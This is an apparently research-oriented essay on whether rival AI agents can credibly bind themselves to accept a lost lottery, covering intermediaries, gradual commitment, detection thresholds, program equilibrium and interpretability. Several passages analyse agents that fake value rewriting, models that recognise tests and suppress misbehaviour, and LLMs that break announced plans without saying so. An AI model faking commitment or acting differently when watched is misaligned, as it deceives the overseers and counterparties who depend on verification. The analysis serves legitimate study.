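A trusted intermediary makes the exchange easy. Each side gives its changed agent to the intermediary, which checks both and releases them together, or returns them if either fails the check. Asokan, Shoup and Waidner designed a procedure for exchanging digital signatures in which the two sides deal directly with each other and call on the intermediary only if one of them cheats or crashes. Either side can always force the exchange to end promptly and fairly without the other's cooperation.

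However, the intermediary has to be able to fix the problem if one side doesn't follow through. Pagnia and colleagues describe one method in which the intermediary holds a copy of an item, or a key that unlocks it, and can supply it if its owner backs out. For value rewriting, B would give the intermediary the power to install the new values in B's agent. If A changes and B then stalls, the intermediary makes B's change for it. B may reasonably object to giving anyone that much access.

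The alternative is to undo A's change. The survey notes that providers of digital services usually can't take them back, because the recipient can keep a private copy. Here, though, the intermediary could restore A's old values if B didn't follow through. That would protect A, but it would require a stored copy of the unchanged agent, and B would want to be sure that nobody could use that copy after the draw.

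The survey also warns that a party may send something other than what it promised. In its example, two anonymous parties want to exchange signed identity cards. One might send a weather forecast instead, or somebody else's valid card, and the second substitution is harder to catch. Similarly, B could deposit an agent that accepts losses but isn't the agent that will decide what to do after the draw.

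Even an intermediary that both sides trust would have to be strong enough to stop the loser from fighting in order to enforce the lottery. To manage the exchange, it only has to be honest and competent until both sides are bound. Two powerful states, or the AI agents acting for them, might find an intermediary who can do this even if nobody could force them to accept a loss.

### Binding a little at a time

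Without an intermediary, the parties could still reduce the risk by changing in small steps. Let q(A) be the probability that A will honour a loss, and q(B) the same for B. As before, honouring every loss costs A 15 on average, and B's honouring every loss gains A 35, so A's expected payoff is

**30 + 35q(B) − 15q(A).**

An agent could set q by tying its disposition to a random number that it will see only after losing. With q at 0.7, it would concede if a random number between 1 and 100 is 70 or less. Deng and Conitzer suggest a similar method, in which a player arranges to be unable to take some action on cloudy days.

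If A raises its q by 0.1, its own expected payoff falls by 1.5 and B's rises by 3.5. If B then does the same, each is 2 better off. Ten such rounds raise each party's expected payoff from 30 to 50. A party that gets no response to its step loses 1.5, instead of the 15 it would lose by making the whole change at once.

But the party that takes the last step loses 1.5 and gets nothing in return, because the other has no further steps to offer, so it will skip that step. Its rival can foresee this and has no reason to take the step before. The same reasoning applies to every earlier step, so neither party takes any. Deng and Conitzer find this result in the Prisoner's Dilemma when players gradually lower the maximum probability with which they can defect. Lockwood and Thomas (2002), in *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, note a similar collapse in a model where two people contribute to a shared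 project over a fixed number of periods.

Deng and Conitzer's solution is to make sure that nobody knows which step is the last. After each step, a random event ends the process with some fixed probability. If either party misses its turn, the process ends and they play with whatever options they have left. With the lottery's payoffs, their condition is that the chance of ending after any step must be no more than 1 − 15/35, or about 57 percent. Suppose the chance is 10 percent and each party halves its remaining probability of fighting on each turn. The party that moves first then has an expected payoff of about 44, and the other about 48. After the first step, the second party gains only slightly by going on, since it would expect about 48.1 rather than the 47.5 it would get by stopping. Larger cuts would tempt it to stop.

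Lockwood and Thomas reach the same result with a different model, in which two players can raise their level of cooperation over time but never lower it. This makes cooperation safer, because neither player can take back what it has given, but it also weakens punishment, because a player can only respond to a cheat by giving no more. A player that gives everything at once has nothing left to withhold, so cooperation has to be gradual. When costs and benefits rise linearly, as they do in the lottery, cooperation can approach the full level if the players value next period's payoff, relative to the same payoff now, at more than the ratio of cost to benefit, which here is 15/35, or about 0.43. Otherwise, there is no cooperation at all.

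Their model has payoffs in every period, while the lottery has a single payoff, but the mathematics is the same if the discount on the next period stands for the chance that the process continues. With a 90 percent chance of continuing and both parties moving at once, the best path raises q to about 52 percent, then 77, then 89, approaching 100 without reaching it. Lockwood and Thomas also find that if payoffs curve smoothly, cooperation stops short of the full level however patient the players are, because near full cooperation the remaining gains are too small to outweigh the temptation to stop.

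The process may still work in practice when the players know which step is last. Deng and Conitzer show that if the players stop after a set number of rounds, what a player can gain by cheating is inversely proportional to the number of rounds. In the lottery, with steps of 0.01, an agent would gain only 0.15 by skipping the last step. An agent that won't break an agreement for 0.15 would complete the process, but one that pursues every gain, however small, would not.

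Gradual change is probably harder to check than a commitment to always accept a loss. At every step, each party has to confirm that the other's chance of accepting has moved from, say, 52 to 77 percent. One counterexample disproves "always", but it takes many trials to tell two percentages apart. The random event that ends the process, like the draw itself, also has to be one that neither side can foresee or manipulate. A party able to inspect its rival this closely could probably rely on a conditional change instead and avoid the exposure.

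Gradual steps make more sense for things that a rival can count. In *Disarmament Games With Resource*, a follow-up to Deng and Conitzer's paper, players give up resources, such as weapons, instead of strategies. Giving up a resource rules out every strategy that depends on it. The paper finds that if players can give up fractions of a resource, they can reach all the desirable outcomes, much as in the original model. The parties to a lottery could reduce their means of fighting in this way, in addition to changing their values.

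### The time it takes

So far, the only downside of changing has been the risk that the rival won't reciprocate. In practice, changing also takes time, and rivals can do other things in the meantime. DiGiovanni divides bargaining between AI agents into two phases. The first lasts until both agents know which program the other has committed to using. In this phase, each agent can commit to limits on its later behaviour, open or close the channels through which it learns about the other's commitments, or prepare by thinking and building new abilities. The agents can commit at different times and in stages, and DiGiovanni doesn't assume that they will reach an equilibrium, in which each responds as well as possible to what the other actually does.

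Neither agent wants to be the first to accept losses, but each may want to be the first to name the odds. If A credibly commits to a draw that it wins 69 percent of the time, B should still accept, but if both make this demand they will fight. DiGiovanni describes an agent that stops receiving information about its rival until it can commit to the program it wants, so that the rival can't gain by committing to a high demand first. He notes that this is risky because the rival might do the same. It would also stop the lottery process, because the agent couldn't check whether its rival has changed.

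Partial commitments may help. One of DiGiovanni's examples is a norm of symmetry in bargaining, written into a model specification (a document describing how an AI model should behave) that outsiders can audit. An agent could use such a norm to commit to even odds before it was able to rewrite its values in a way its rival could check. The norm would remove much of the reason to race over the odds without exposing the agent, which could still refuse the draw. DiGiovanni's model assumes that all commitments are fully credible and leaves out the choices of the agents' human developers, so it is more useful for understanding the order of moves than for understanding how commitments become credible.

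The time an agent spends becoming inspectable can also undo the bargain. Clifton expects this pressure to be greatest early in a period when several AGIs are rapidly gaining power. Suppose A pauses to redesign itself and its chance of winning a fight falls from 50 to 40 percent. A's fight payoff drops to 20 and B's rises to 40. An even draw is still better for both, but B's position is now stronger. If B isn't yet bound to the agreed odds, it can reopen them and demand up to an 80 percent chance of winning the draw, when before it could demand at most 70. If A's chance falls to 30 percent, B expects 50 from a fight and gains nothing by accepting an even draw instead.

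Agreeing on the odds early doesn't prevent this, because B can back out until its own change is complete. It would be safer for both to pause together and check each other at short intervals, so that neither falls far enough behind to be worth attacking. That protects them from each other, but a third developer that kept going would gain on both.

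## How sure must a party be that its rival is bound?

An agent can do better by entering the draw even if it thinks its rival is slightly more likely than not to be unbound. As before, a bound agent A averages 50 if its rival B is bound too and 15 if B isn't, while fighting from the start would bring it 30. If A thinks the chance that B is unbound is e, the draw is worth 50 − 35e to A, which is more than 30 as long as e is below 4/7, or about 57 percent.

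A can tolerate this much doubt partly because a fight in the example is very wasteful, so A has a lot to gain if B turns out to be bound. A can also still fight for the stake on even terms if it wins the draw and B attacks. If a surprise attack would instead leave the winner with nothing, A would get nothing from an unbound rival whichever way the draw went. The draw would then be worth 50(1 − e), and the limit would fall to 40 percent. A winner therefore has reason to maintain its defences, even against a rival it mostly trusts.

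In general, with even odds, A's average against an unbound rival is half its fight payoff. With a stake of V and a cost of c to each side, the draw is worth at least as much as a fight if

**e ≤ 4c/(V + 2c).**

For a stake of 100, the limits are:

| Cost of a fight to each side | Fight payoff | Most doubt A can accept | Most doubt if a surprise attack takes everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | 57% | 40% |
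| 10 | 40 | 33% | 20% |
| 2 | 48 | 7.7% | 4% |
| 0.1 | 49.9 | 0.4% | 0.2% |

When each side would lose little by fighting, a party must be nearly certain that its rival is bound before it prefers a lottery. The draw saves each side only c, but if A trusts a rival that isn't bound, it loses half its fight payoff, which approaches a quarter of the stake as c shrinks. Two AI agents that could settle a dispute by a quick and nearly harmless act of sabotage would have to know each other extremely well before either preferred a lottery.

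The doubt e must cover every way B might be unbound. A may have misread B's agent, B may later reverse the change, or an unmodified copy may survive. If these three risks are independent and each is 3 percent, e is almost 9 percent. That much doubt hardly matters if a fight costs 20, but it is too much if a fight costs 2.

These figures apply to risk-neutral parties, which care only about average payoffs, facing a single draw with no reputation to protect. An agent that cares only about getting the stake, and not at all about the damage from a fight, would prefer to fight if it had any doubt that its rival was bound. If the parties expected more disputes with each other, a loser would be less likely to attack because it would give up the gains from later lotteries, so its rival could accept a less thorough check.

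### What deters a pretender

So far e has been a fixed number, but B chooses whether to be bound. If A will draw without checking whenever it thinks e is below 57 percent, B gains by pretending to be bound, and A's estimate is then badly wrong. In the story that opens Miller and colleagues' paper, a paperclip-making AGI considers faking a change to its utility function but decides that the chance of getting caught is too high.

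An undetected pretender gets 65 on average, against 50 for an agent that really binds itself. If A catches the pretence before the draw, they fight and B gets 30. B's average from pretending is therefore 65 minus 35 times the chance of detection, which is no better than 50 if that chance is at least 3/7, or about 43 percent. In general, writing f for the fight payoff, pretence doesn't pay if

**chance of detection ≥ f/(f + 2c).**

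If a fight costs only 2, the required chance is about 92 percent. The detection threshold and the limit on doubt always add up to 100 percent, so both are harder to meet when fighting costs less. This corresponds to Halpern and colleagues' condition on coarse preferences, which work as a commitment only if the other player is likely enough to notice a switch.

A real check will also fail some agents that are bound, so its strength depends on how often a pretender passes compared with an honest agent. An honest agent gains 20 each time it passes and a pretender gains 35, so pretending brings no advantage if the pretender passes at most 4/7 as often. If a fight costs 2, the gains are 2 and 26, and the pretender must pass at most 1/13 as often. A check that passes 99 percent of honest agents and 10 percent of pretenders would then be too weak. One that passes 20 percent of honest agents and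 1 percent of pretenders would be strong enough, but two honest parties would end up fighting four times in five.

Deterrence doesn't help when a rival is unbound by accident, having tried and failed to rewrite its values, so A has to rely on the result of the check. Suppose a fight costs 2, A initially thinks B is equally likely to be bound or unbound, and honest agents always pass. If the check catches 90 percent of unbound agents, there is a 9 percent chance that B is unbound after it passes, and A should refuse. If the check catches 95 percent, that chance is just under 5 percent, and A should draw.

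The chance of detection may also change over time. Later in their story, Miller and colleagues describe superintelligent agents that use much of their new resources to find better ways to seem trustworthy, "falsely or not". The required 43 or 92 percent is the chance of catching the best pretence B can manage at the time, so a check good enough for this year's agents may be too weak for next year's.

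### Would A act on a failed check?

The calculation for imperfect checks assumes that A refuses to draw whenever B fails, but A might not refuse. Suppose the check fails 1 percent of honest agents and everyone expects B to be bound, because B would not gain by pretending. If B fails, A should conclude that this is a false alarm and draw anyway, since refusing would forgo 20. But if A ignores failures, B has a reason to pretend.

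In game theory, Bagwell's *Commitment and observability in games* (1995) showed that the advantage of moving first disappears if the second player sees the first player's move with even slight noise. Huck and Müller's *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (1998) uses a small example. The first player chooses S or C, and the second player sees a signal of that choice before choosing S or C. The second player always does best by matching the first player's choice. The first player gets 4.80 German marks if both choose S, 3.20 if both choose C, 6.40 if only the second player chooses S, and 1.60 if only the first player does.

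If the signal is always right, the first player chooses S, the second matches it, and the first gets 4.80. If the signal is wrong 1 percent of the time, a second player that is sure the first chose S will treat a signal of C as an error and choose S anyway. The first player can then switch to C and get 6.40. The only stable outcome without randomising is for both to choose C, with the second player ignoring the signal. The lottery has the same structure if S means becoming bound for the first player, B, and agreeing to draw for the second, A. Without randomising, B stays unbound, A refuses to draw, and they fight.

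van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this depends on ruling out randomised strategies. The game Bagwell analysed always has another equilibrium, in which the players do randomise, and when the noise is small its outcome is close to what the first player would get if everyone could see its move. In Huck and Müller's example, the first player chooses C just often enough to make the second unsure what a signal of C means. The second player always responds to a signal of S with S, and to a signal of C with S slightly less than half the time.

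The lottery has an equilibrium like this too. If the check is wrong 1 percent of the time in either direction, B pretends to be bound about 1.3 percent of the time, and A refuses to draw after about 44 percent of failures. A averages 49.5 and B 49.9, so they lose almost nothing. With a 10 percent error rate, B pretends about 13 percent of the time and A averages 45.5, which is still much better than fighting. B will ever bind itself only if the check meets the same detection threshold as before. Bagwell's result therefore shows that a party can't expect its rival to be bound all the time if its check sometimes fails honest agents and it decides afterward what each failure means. It doesn't show that the lottery needs a perfect check.

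Fighting is also a stable outcome, because if A is convinced that B is unbound, it will treat a passed check as an error. This outcome looks less robust in the lottery than in Bagwell's game, where a first player that commits and isn't believed does worse than if it hadn't committed (1.60 against 3.20 in the example). In the lottery, a bound agent still gets its 30 if its rival refuses to draw, so B loses nothing by binding itself and gains if there is some chance that A will trust the check. If rewriting its values has a downside for B, however, that chance must be high enough to make up for it.

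Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, show that in almost all games of this kind, at least one of the reasonable outcomes without noise survives approximately when there is a little noise. The exceptions are games whose payoffs happen to coincide in certain ways. The lottery has a coincidence in its payoffs, since a fight pays 30 whether or not B is bound, so the general theorem may not apply to it. For the lottery, the reassurance comes from the randomised equilibrium above.

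### What people do, and what exact reasoners might do

Huck and Müller tested Bagwell's prediction on 120 economics students in Berlin. Each played five rounds, with a new partner every time, and the signal was wrong 0, 1 or 10 percent of the time. With 1 percent noise, 19 of the 20 first players chose S in the last round. With 10 percent noise, only 7 of 20 chose S in the first round, but 14 did in the fifth. In another session with 10 percent noise and ten rounds, 9 of 11 chose S in each of the last three rounds. The second players mostly trusted the signal, answering a signal of S with C only 16 times out of 212 across the noisy sessions. The first players learned to count on this.

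The experiment was small and the sums were modest. Huck and Müller also had too few last-round responses to a signal of C to test well whether second players treat it as the randomised equilibrium predicts. Still, the results suggest that a commitment seen through a slightly noisy signal usually works between people. It is less clear whether it would work between AI agents, since the students succeeded by not reasoning as Bagwell's argument requires.

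*The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, commitment loses its value if the second player has to pay even a small cost to see the first player's move, and that allowing for imperfect rationality restores that value. Kim makes a similar point in *Proposing New Equilibrium Concepts in Dynamic Games with Noisy Signals*, arguing that the standard theory is wrong about what a sensible player would believe. In his example, an employer sees a result that would occur only once in 10,000 times if the worker had made the expected effort. The standard theory requires the employer to keep believing that the worker made the effort and was unlucky. Kim would let the employer conclude that the worker slacked, and he shows that this looser rule restores the first mover's advantage.

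An agent that reasons exactly as the standard theory requires could get the same benefit by deciding in advance to refuse any rival that fails the check, whatever it thinks the failure means. With a 1 percent false-alarm rate, A loses only 0.2 on average under this rule, because it gives up 20 once in a hundred draws with an honest rival. But the rule is another commitment that B has to believe in. B can look for the rule when it inspects A if A's willingness to accept a loss depends on the result of the check and not on A's opinion of B.

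The difficulty also goes away if honest agents never fail the check. A single failure then proves that B is unbound, and A cannot dismiss it as a false alarm. B can be bound all the time as long as the check catches at least 43 percent of pretenders. A check that finds conclusive evidence of pretence half the time may therefore be more useful than one that gives a usually correct score. A hidden instruction to attack after losing would be hard to dispute, whereas an unusual pattern of answers might have an innocent explanation.

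### Paying to look

A thorough inspection takes money and time and may expose secrets, so a party that feels confident will be tempted to skip it. *The Fragility of Commitment* studies this situation, and in its games the second player ends up behaving as if it couldn't see the first player's move. The lottery does better because each side can act unpredictably. Suppose a perfect check lowers A's payoff by 1. B gains nothing by pretending to be bound if A checks three times in seven, and A gains nothing by skipping the check if B pretends one time in fifteen, because the check saves A 15 whenever B is unbound. At these frequencies, A averages about 47.7 and B averages 50.

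In *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, Pelosse (2024) studies a contest where the second player can pay for a more precise signal of the first player's move, and similarly finds a randomised equilibrium that preserves the full value of commitment. But the check must cost little compared with what the lottery saves. In the running example, A would rather fight than take part in this arrangement if the check costs more than about 8.6. If a fight costs 2, that limit falls to about 1.8.

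### A rare proof or a constant hint

A may be able to see B's values only some of the time. *Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) studies this case with a model in which people with different preferences meet at random and the preferences that earn more spread. According to *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"* (Pardo, 2017), the surprising result is that a strict equilibrium (one in which each player would do worse by changing its behaviour alone) may stop being stable if players sometimes get a signal that fully reveals the other's preferences, even if this happens very rarely. Pardo then shows that if the signal is almost uninformative, every strict equilibrium is stable however often players receive it.

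In the lottery, certain proof that a rival is bound can help even if it is rarely available. Agents in a population that always fights average 30. A new kind of agent also fights, except when it can see for certain that its rival is the same kind, in which case they hold the lottery and both honour the result. If two such agents can see each other's values 1 percent of the time, they average 30.2 when they meet, and they never do worse than the others. A hint that comes from a pretender almost as often as from an honest agent would be no use to them, even if they got it every time, because a hint helps only if pretenders pass at most 4/7 as often as honest agents.

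However, an agent that draws only when it has proof gains little from the lottery if proof is rare. The model also concerns a large population over many generations, in which tiny advantages accumulate. For two agents with one dispute, an extra 0.2 on average is barely worth the trouble of rewriting their values.

### Instructions that the rival cannot see

So far B has been a single agent, but a party usually includes someone who controls the agent, and that person's instructions may be hidden. In *Game-Playing Agents*, Katz (1991) asked whether a contract between a principal and an agent can work as a commitment if outsiders can't see it. For example, a firm might promise its negotiator a bonus for refusing low offers. Katz found that a hidden contract doesn't change the equilibrium outcomes, provided everyone knows that the principal and agent have the same preferences over income and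 effort and that some contract would solve the ordinary problems of managing the agent.

In the lottery, therefore, a developer gains nothing by announcing that it has told its agent to accept a loss. If A can't see the instructions, or if the developer can quietly replace them after A has looked, A should assume that B's agent will do whatever suits its developer after the draw, which means fighting if it loses. The chance e must therefore apply to the instructions in force after the draw, however well A could see the earlier ones.

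Katz also thought his conditions typically fail. When they do, a contract written only to motivate an agent or share risk can credibly commit the principal as a side effect. Similarly, a developer that had trained its agents to respect rulings against them because its customers wanted this might be easier to believe than one that made the change just before a draw. A rival should still ask whether the developer would lose more business by secretly reversing that training than it would gain from the stake.

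Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, make a more hopeful argument about hidden contracts, though it applies better to threats than to lotteries. In their example, player 1 offers player 2 either $1 or $5 out of $6, and both get nothing if player 2 refuses. Player 2 would accept $1 if it decided for itself, but it can pay to hire an agent who earns a fee only by refusing $1 or accepting $5. Player 1 can see that there is an agent but not what the contract pays for. It will offer $5 if it thinks there is at least an 80 percent chance that the agent has this contract. Koçkesen and Ok argue that it should think so, because nobody would pay for an agent only to have it accept $1.

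This works because player 2 has nothing to gain by cheating. Once player 1 offers $5, a tough agent and a soft one both accept it, and nobody finds out whether the agent would have refused $1. In the lottery, however, an agent that has promised to accept a loss will lose the draw half the time, and each time its party would gain 30 by breaking the promise. An honest party gains 20 from A's trust, while a party that plans to break the promise gains 35 and so would be willing to spend more to win that trust. A therefore learns very little from seeing B spend heavily on rewriting its agent.

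Koçkesen and Ok also assume that player 2 and its agent can't renegotiate their contract once the game has started. That may be reasonable for a negotiator halfway through a deal, but in a lottery, the loser's developer has its strongest reason to rewrite the agent's instructions just after the draw.

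## Can willingness to accept a loss be read from behaviour, code or weights?

To find out whether B is bound, A can watch how B's agent behaves, read the program it runs, or examine its weights. A check that honest agents always pass deters pretence if it catches 43 percent of pretenders, or 92 percent if each side loses only 2 in a fight. Checks on a simple program written to be easy to read could probably meet either standard. Checks on the neural networks that developers build often meet neither.

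### Do AI agents do what they announce?

The easiest evidence to obtain is what an agent says it will do. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often large language models act as they have announced. Groups of five agents played a game for ten rounds. In each round, every agent first wrote a private plan, stating the action it intended and what it would tell the others. The agents then made public announcements in turn, and each chose its action in private. Afterwards they saw what everyone had done and gave each other trust scores from 1 to 5. The announcements were not binding, and each agent was instructed to maximise its own outcome.

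OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Meta's Llama-4-Maverick and Anthropic's Claude-Opus-4.6 each played six games. In the Diner's Dilemma, the group splits a restaurant bill equally, so each diner gains by ordering the expensive dish. GPT-5.2 broke 96.7 percent of its announcements in this game but only 15.3 percent in Weakest Link, where everyone's reward depends on whoever makes the least effort. Claude broke none in Weakest Link and 61.9 percent in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where one player must bear a cost or all of them suffer. Llama ranged from 10.2 percent in a fishing game to 98.6 percent in a game about a bar that is only fun when it is less than half full. A good record in one game is therefore poor evidence about behaviour in another, including a lottery for an indivisible stake, which was not one of the six.

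In the games where agents broke the most announcements, more than 90 percent of the breaches were already in the agents' private plans, so a rival who could read the plans would have predicted those breaches. But in the Volunteer's Dilemma, only 4.5 percent of GPT-5.2's breaches were in its plans, so the rival would have missed most of them. The prompts also stated that the plans were private, and an agent that expected its rival to read its plan might write a different one. Shi and colleagues caution that the plans are text the model generates and may not reflect what determines its choices.

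The parties hold a lottery only once, so the first round of a repeated game is the closest comparison. In the Diner's Dilemma, Claude broke every announcement in the first round and 6 percent in the second, after it had seen the results. In a game about contributing to a shared pool, GPT-5.2 and Claude both broke nearly all their announcements at first and few by the end. A one-off lottery has no later rounds in which agents could become more honest, as these models did.

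An agent can also be honest without being willing to accept a loss. When Claude and GPT-5.2 played the Diner's Dilemma together, both began by announcing the cheap dish and ordering the expensive one about 90 percent of the time. By the fourth round, both were truthfully announcing the expensive dish. Their trust in each other rose from about 1.3 to 4.0, though neither had started to cooperate. Llama seemed to treat announcements as promises and earned less as a result. When one Llama agent played with four Claude agents, it earned 0.02 per round, while the Claude agents earned 2.62.

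*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a companion study by the same group, used single-round games. Nine models broke their announcements in 56.6 percent of scenarios on average. The experimenters assigned the announcements, so the models had not chosen the promises they broke. Another AI model scored the written reasoning in 20,428 of these cases and found that most of the models usually broke their word without mentioning it. Someone checking the reasoning for signs of betrayal would often have found none.

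These results come from agents that nobody had tried to bind, so they don't show how an agent would behave after value rewriting. They do show that A should give almost no weight to an announcement alone.

People may accept a lost draw more readily if they agreed to it beforehand. Oechssler and colleagues registered an experiment to test this in *Mutual agreement and procedural fairness* (2025). It pairs online participants in Britain as a Blue player and a Red player. A wheel gives Blue a three-in-four chance of winning £10 and Red a one-in-four chance, and the loser gets nothing. Either player can then reject the result, which leaves both with £1. In the control group, the experimenters assign players to this wheel at random. In the main treatment, both players have to choose it over a separate gamble that gives each of them a one-in-four chance of £3. The researchers predicted that Red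 players who had chosen the unfair wheel would reject a loss less often.

The team has published no paper or data. In updates to the registration, it reported no significant differences after the first comparison, a second in which players had to state their agreement explicitly, or a third in which a rejection left both players with nothing. The team then added a version in which an outside observer decides whether to reject, but the registration gives no result for it. The original design could reliably detect only a fall in rejections of about 15 percentage points or more, so a smaller effect may exist. Even so, the registration gives A no reason to treat a person's agreement to a draw as good evidence of what that person will do after losing it.

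### Small losses and one large one

A could test how B's agent responds to actual losses instead of relying on announcements. If the tests resembled the real draw and a fight cost 2, seeing the agent concede 38 times in a row would be enough. At that cost, A can accept at most a 7.7 percent chance that B will fight after losing, and an agent that fought that often would have less than a 5 percent chance of conceding all 38 times. Four losses would be enough if a fight cost 20, and about 750 if it cost 0.1, which is a manageable number for software.

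But tests with small stakes do not resemble the real draw, because a patient pretender has reason to behave like an honest agent in them. Suppose A and B hold practice draws in which the stake is smaller and the costs of fighting shrink in proportion. A pretender that loses a practice draw for a stake of 1 could fight and expect 0.30, but A would then refuse the real draw, and the pretender would get 30 from the main dispute instead of 65. It will therefore concede, giving up 0.30 to protect a gain of 35. It is tempted to fight only if 30 percent of the practice stake is more than 35, which requires a stake of at least 117, more than the real one. If it thought passing gave it only an even chance of winning A's trust, a practice stake of 59 would tempt it.

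Small tests can mislead A even if B is not pretending. Suppose B tries to train its agent to have a penalty of 31 for fighting after a fair loss, but the training produces a penalty of only 5. With a stake of 10, fighting is worth 3 before the penalty, so the agent concedes every time. With a stake of 100, fighting is worth 30, so the agent fights. An agent that gives weight to its rival's goal would be easier to test, because the weight it needs does not depend on the stake if the costs of fighting grow in proportion to the stake.

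A could instead make the agent believe that it has lost the full stake, perhaps by running copies of it in a simulation, though letting a rival hold copies creates other problems. This works only if the agent can't tell a simulation from reality. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) reports growing evidence that sufficiently capable models can recognise tests and suppress misbehaviour during them, so good behaviour in tests is no longer strong evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

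To address this, the paper proposes also examining the model's internal activity. Auditors train a probe, a simple classifier that takes this activity as input, to predict whether the model is in a test or in real use. If the probe does better than chance, the model has information that would let it behave differently in the two settings. An honest agent may also notice that it is in a test, so this doesn't show that B is unbound, but A can use it to judge how far to trust B's good behaviour. A test is particularly easy to recognise when the lottery depends on a public event, such as the weather on an agreed date, because an agent with access to a forecast or a window can tell whether the draw has really happened.

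### Programs that read each other

If B's agent is an ordinary computer program, A can read its instructions, or source code, instead of guessing from its behaviour. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz described a situation in which this solves the commitment problem, which he called program equilibrium. Two designers each hand in a program, and each program reads the other's source code before it acts. The programs are in equilibrium if neither designer could do better by handing in a different one.

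The choice of whether to be bound is a Prisoner's Dilemma, because each party gains by staying unbound whatever its rival does, yet both are better off if both are bound than if neither is. Suppose both designers submit a program that accepts a loss if the other program is identical to it, and fights otherwise. Each designer then expects 50. A designer who submits anything else can expect at most 30, because the rival program will fight. Neither has a reason to switch, so both honour the lottery without a court or a penalty.

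In Filan's interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld, who studies how AI systems can cooperate, says that researchers have proposed this setting several times since about 1984 and that the early papers all arrived at the same program, which cooperates if the two programs are equal and otherwise defects. He explains that this is fragile, because the programs differ if one copy has an extra space or says "if the programs are different, defect, else cooperate" instead. Rivals who build their agents separately would have to agree on every character.

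Less exact comparisons are easy to fool. Oesterheld recalls an earlier tournament in which many programs searched their opponents' code for particular words. He thinks the winner contained such words and defected anyway.

### Cooperation by proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) replaced the test for identical code with a test of what the other program will do. Its program FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate, then cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as the rules of proof are sound, no opponent can exploit FairBot, because it cooperates only with programs that will cooperate in return.

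When two FairBots meet, each waits for proof about the other. An earlier section left this circle open, since both accepting a loss and both fighting seem consistent. A theorem proved by the logician Martin Löb settles it. It states that if a formal system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can also prove S. Let S be the statement that both programs will accept a loss. The argument then goes as follows:

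1. Each program accepts a loss if it finds a proof that the other will.
2. If S had a proof, each program would find it and accept, so S would be true.
3. Anyone who has read both programs can prove step 2, and so can the programs.
4. By Löb's theorem, S is therefore provable.
5. Each program finds a proof, and both accept.

Vladimir Slepnev first proved this result for FairBot. The two programs can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages or use somewhat different systems of logic.

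FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, which Barasz and colleagues regard as a mistake. Their second program, PrudentBot, also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It cooperates with FairBot and with itself, but defects against any program that cooperates unconditionally. In the lottery, PrudentBot would get 65 from a rival that accepts any loss and 50 from one that accepts conditionally. An agent that might meet PrudentBot therefore has a strong reason to make its own acceptance conditional.

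Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study programs with limited time, which search only for proofs of up to k characters. One of these, DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), is a version of FairBot with this limit, and no opponent can exploit it either. Its mirror image, CUPOD, cooperates unless it finds a proof that the opponent will defect. Against a program that always defects, CUPOD cooperates if its limit is 10 characters, because the proof is longer than that, but it finds the proof and defects if its limit is a billion.

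Two CUPODs defect against each other if their proof limit is high enough, even though CUPOD seems the friendlier of the two programs. Each defects if it can prove that the other will, and the reasoning from Löb's theorem that makes two FairBots cooperate lets them prove that both will defect. An agent that honours a lottery unless it can prove that its rival will fight may therefore fight an exact copy of itself, while two copies of an agent that demands proof of acceptance will both accept. Critch and colleagues conclude that even fully visible programs can behave in ways their designers don't expect. The designers of lottery agents should probably work out what the two programs will do together before relying on them.

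These proof searches are impractical because the programs go through every possible string of characters in alphabetical order. Critch and colleagues expect their results to hold for real verification software, which searches more cleverly. Oesterheld has also worked on programs that run each other instead of proving things. A program that always runs its opponent would never finish against a copy of itself, since each would run the other forever. His program instead cooperates without running its opponent a small fraction of the time, and otherwise runs the opponent and copies its choice. If that fraction is 5 percent, a chain of programs running each other stops after 20 steps on average. An agent using this method in the lottery would occasionally accept a loss to an unbound rival, which would lower its average from 30 to 29.25.

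### Why undecidable programs are not a problem

No general method can work out what every possible program will do. Barasz and colleagues note that it is easy to write two programs whose behaviour toward each other their logic can neither prove nor disprove. But A only needs a method that works on B's program, and B wants to pass the check. B can therefore choose a program with a short proof that it will accept a loss, or write the proof and give it to A, since checking a proof is much easier than finding one.

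A can treat the lack of a proof as a failed check, whether B is hiding something or its program is merely complicated. An honest agent whose code is unreadable then gets 30 from a fight instead of the 50 it would get from the draw if its code were readable. Critch and colleagues point out that programs like theirs give others an incentive to be readable. Miller and colleagues expect AGIs to adopt goals that others can check from their code because of the same incentive.

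Such a proof still has two limits. It covers only the code that B handed over, which may not be the code that runs after the draw. It also covers only a choice between two labelled actions, whereas a real agent that has lost a draw can do thousands of things, some of which may be sabotage. A proof that the program will output "concede" is worth little if the program can also hire someone to damage the stake. B would have to prove that none of its possible actions amounts to fighting, and the parties would first have to agree on a definition of fighting precise enough to use in a proof.

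### Why weights are harder to read

The program that runs a neural network is short and may be identical for an agent that accepts losses and one that doesn't. The difference is in the weights. Llama 3.3 70B, the model used in two of the audits below, has about 70 billion of them. Training adjusts them all together, and no single weight contains a rule about lotteries, so A can't look up what the agent will do after a loss.

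The question is decidable in principle. A network that gives an answer of limited length always finishes, so A could run B's agent on every message it might receive. But if the network recognises 100,000 word fragments, there are 10^50 possible messages of just ten fragments. A proof covering all messages at once would have to follow billions of multiplications and additions, and nobody knows how to do this for "the agent will not fight after losing" in a model of this size.

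Researchers can look for patterns in a network's internal activity and infer what it represents, much as the probes described above infer whether a model has recognised a test. They can also question the model in unusual ways, but neither method gives proof. To test these methods, researchers plant a behaviour in a model and check whether someone who hasn't been told what it is can find it.

### Searching for planted behaviour

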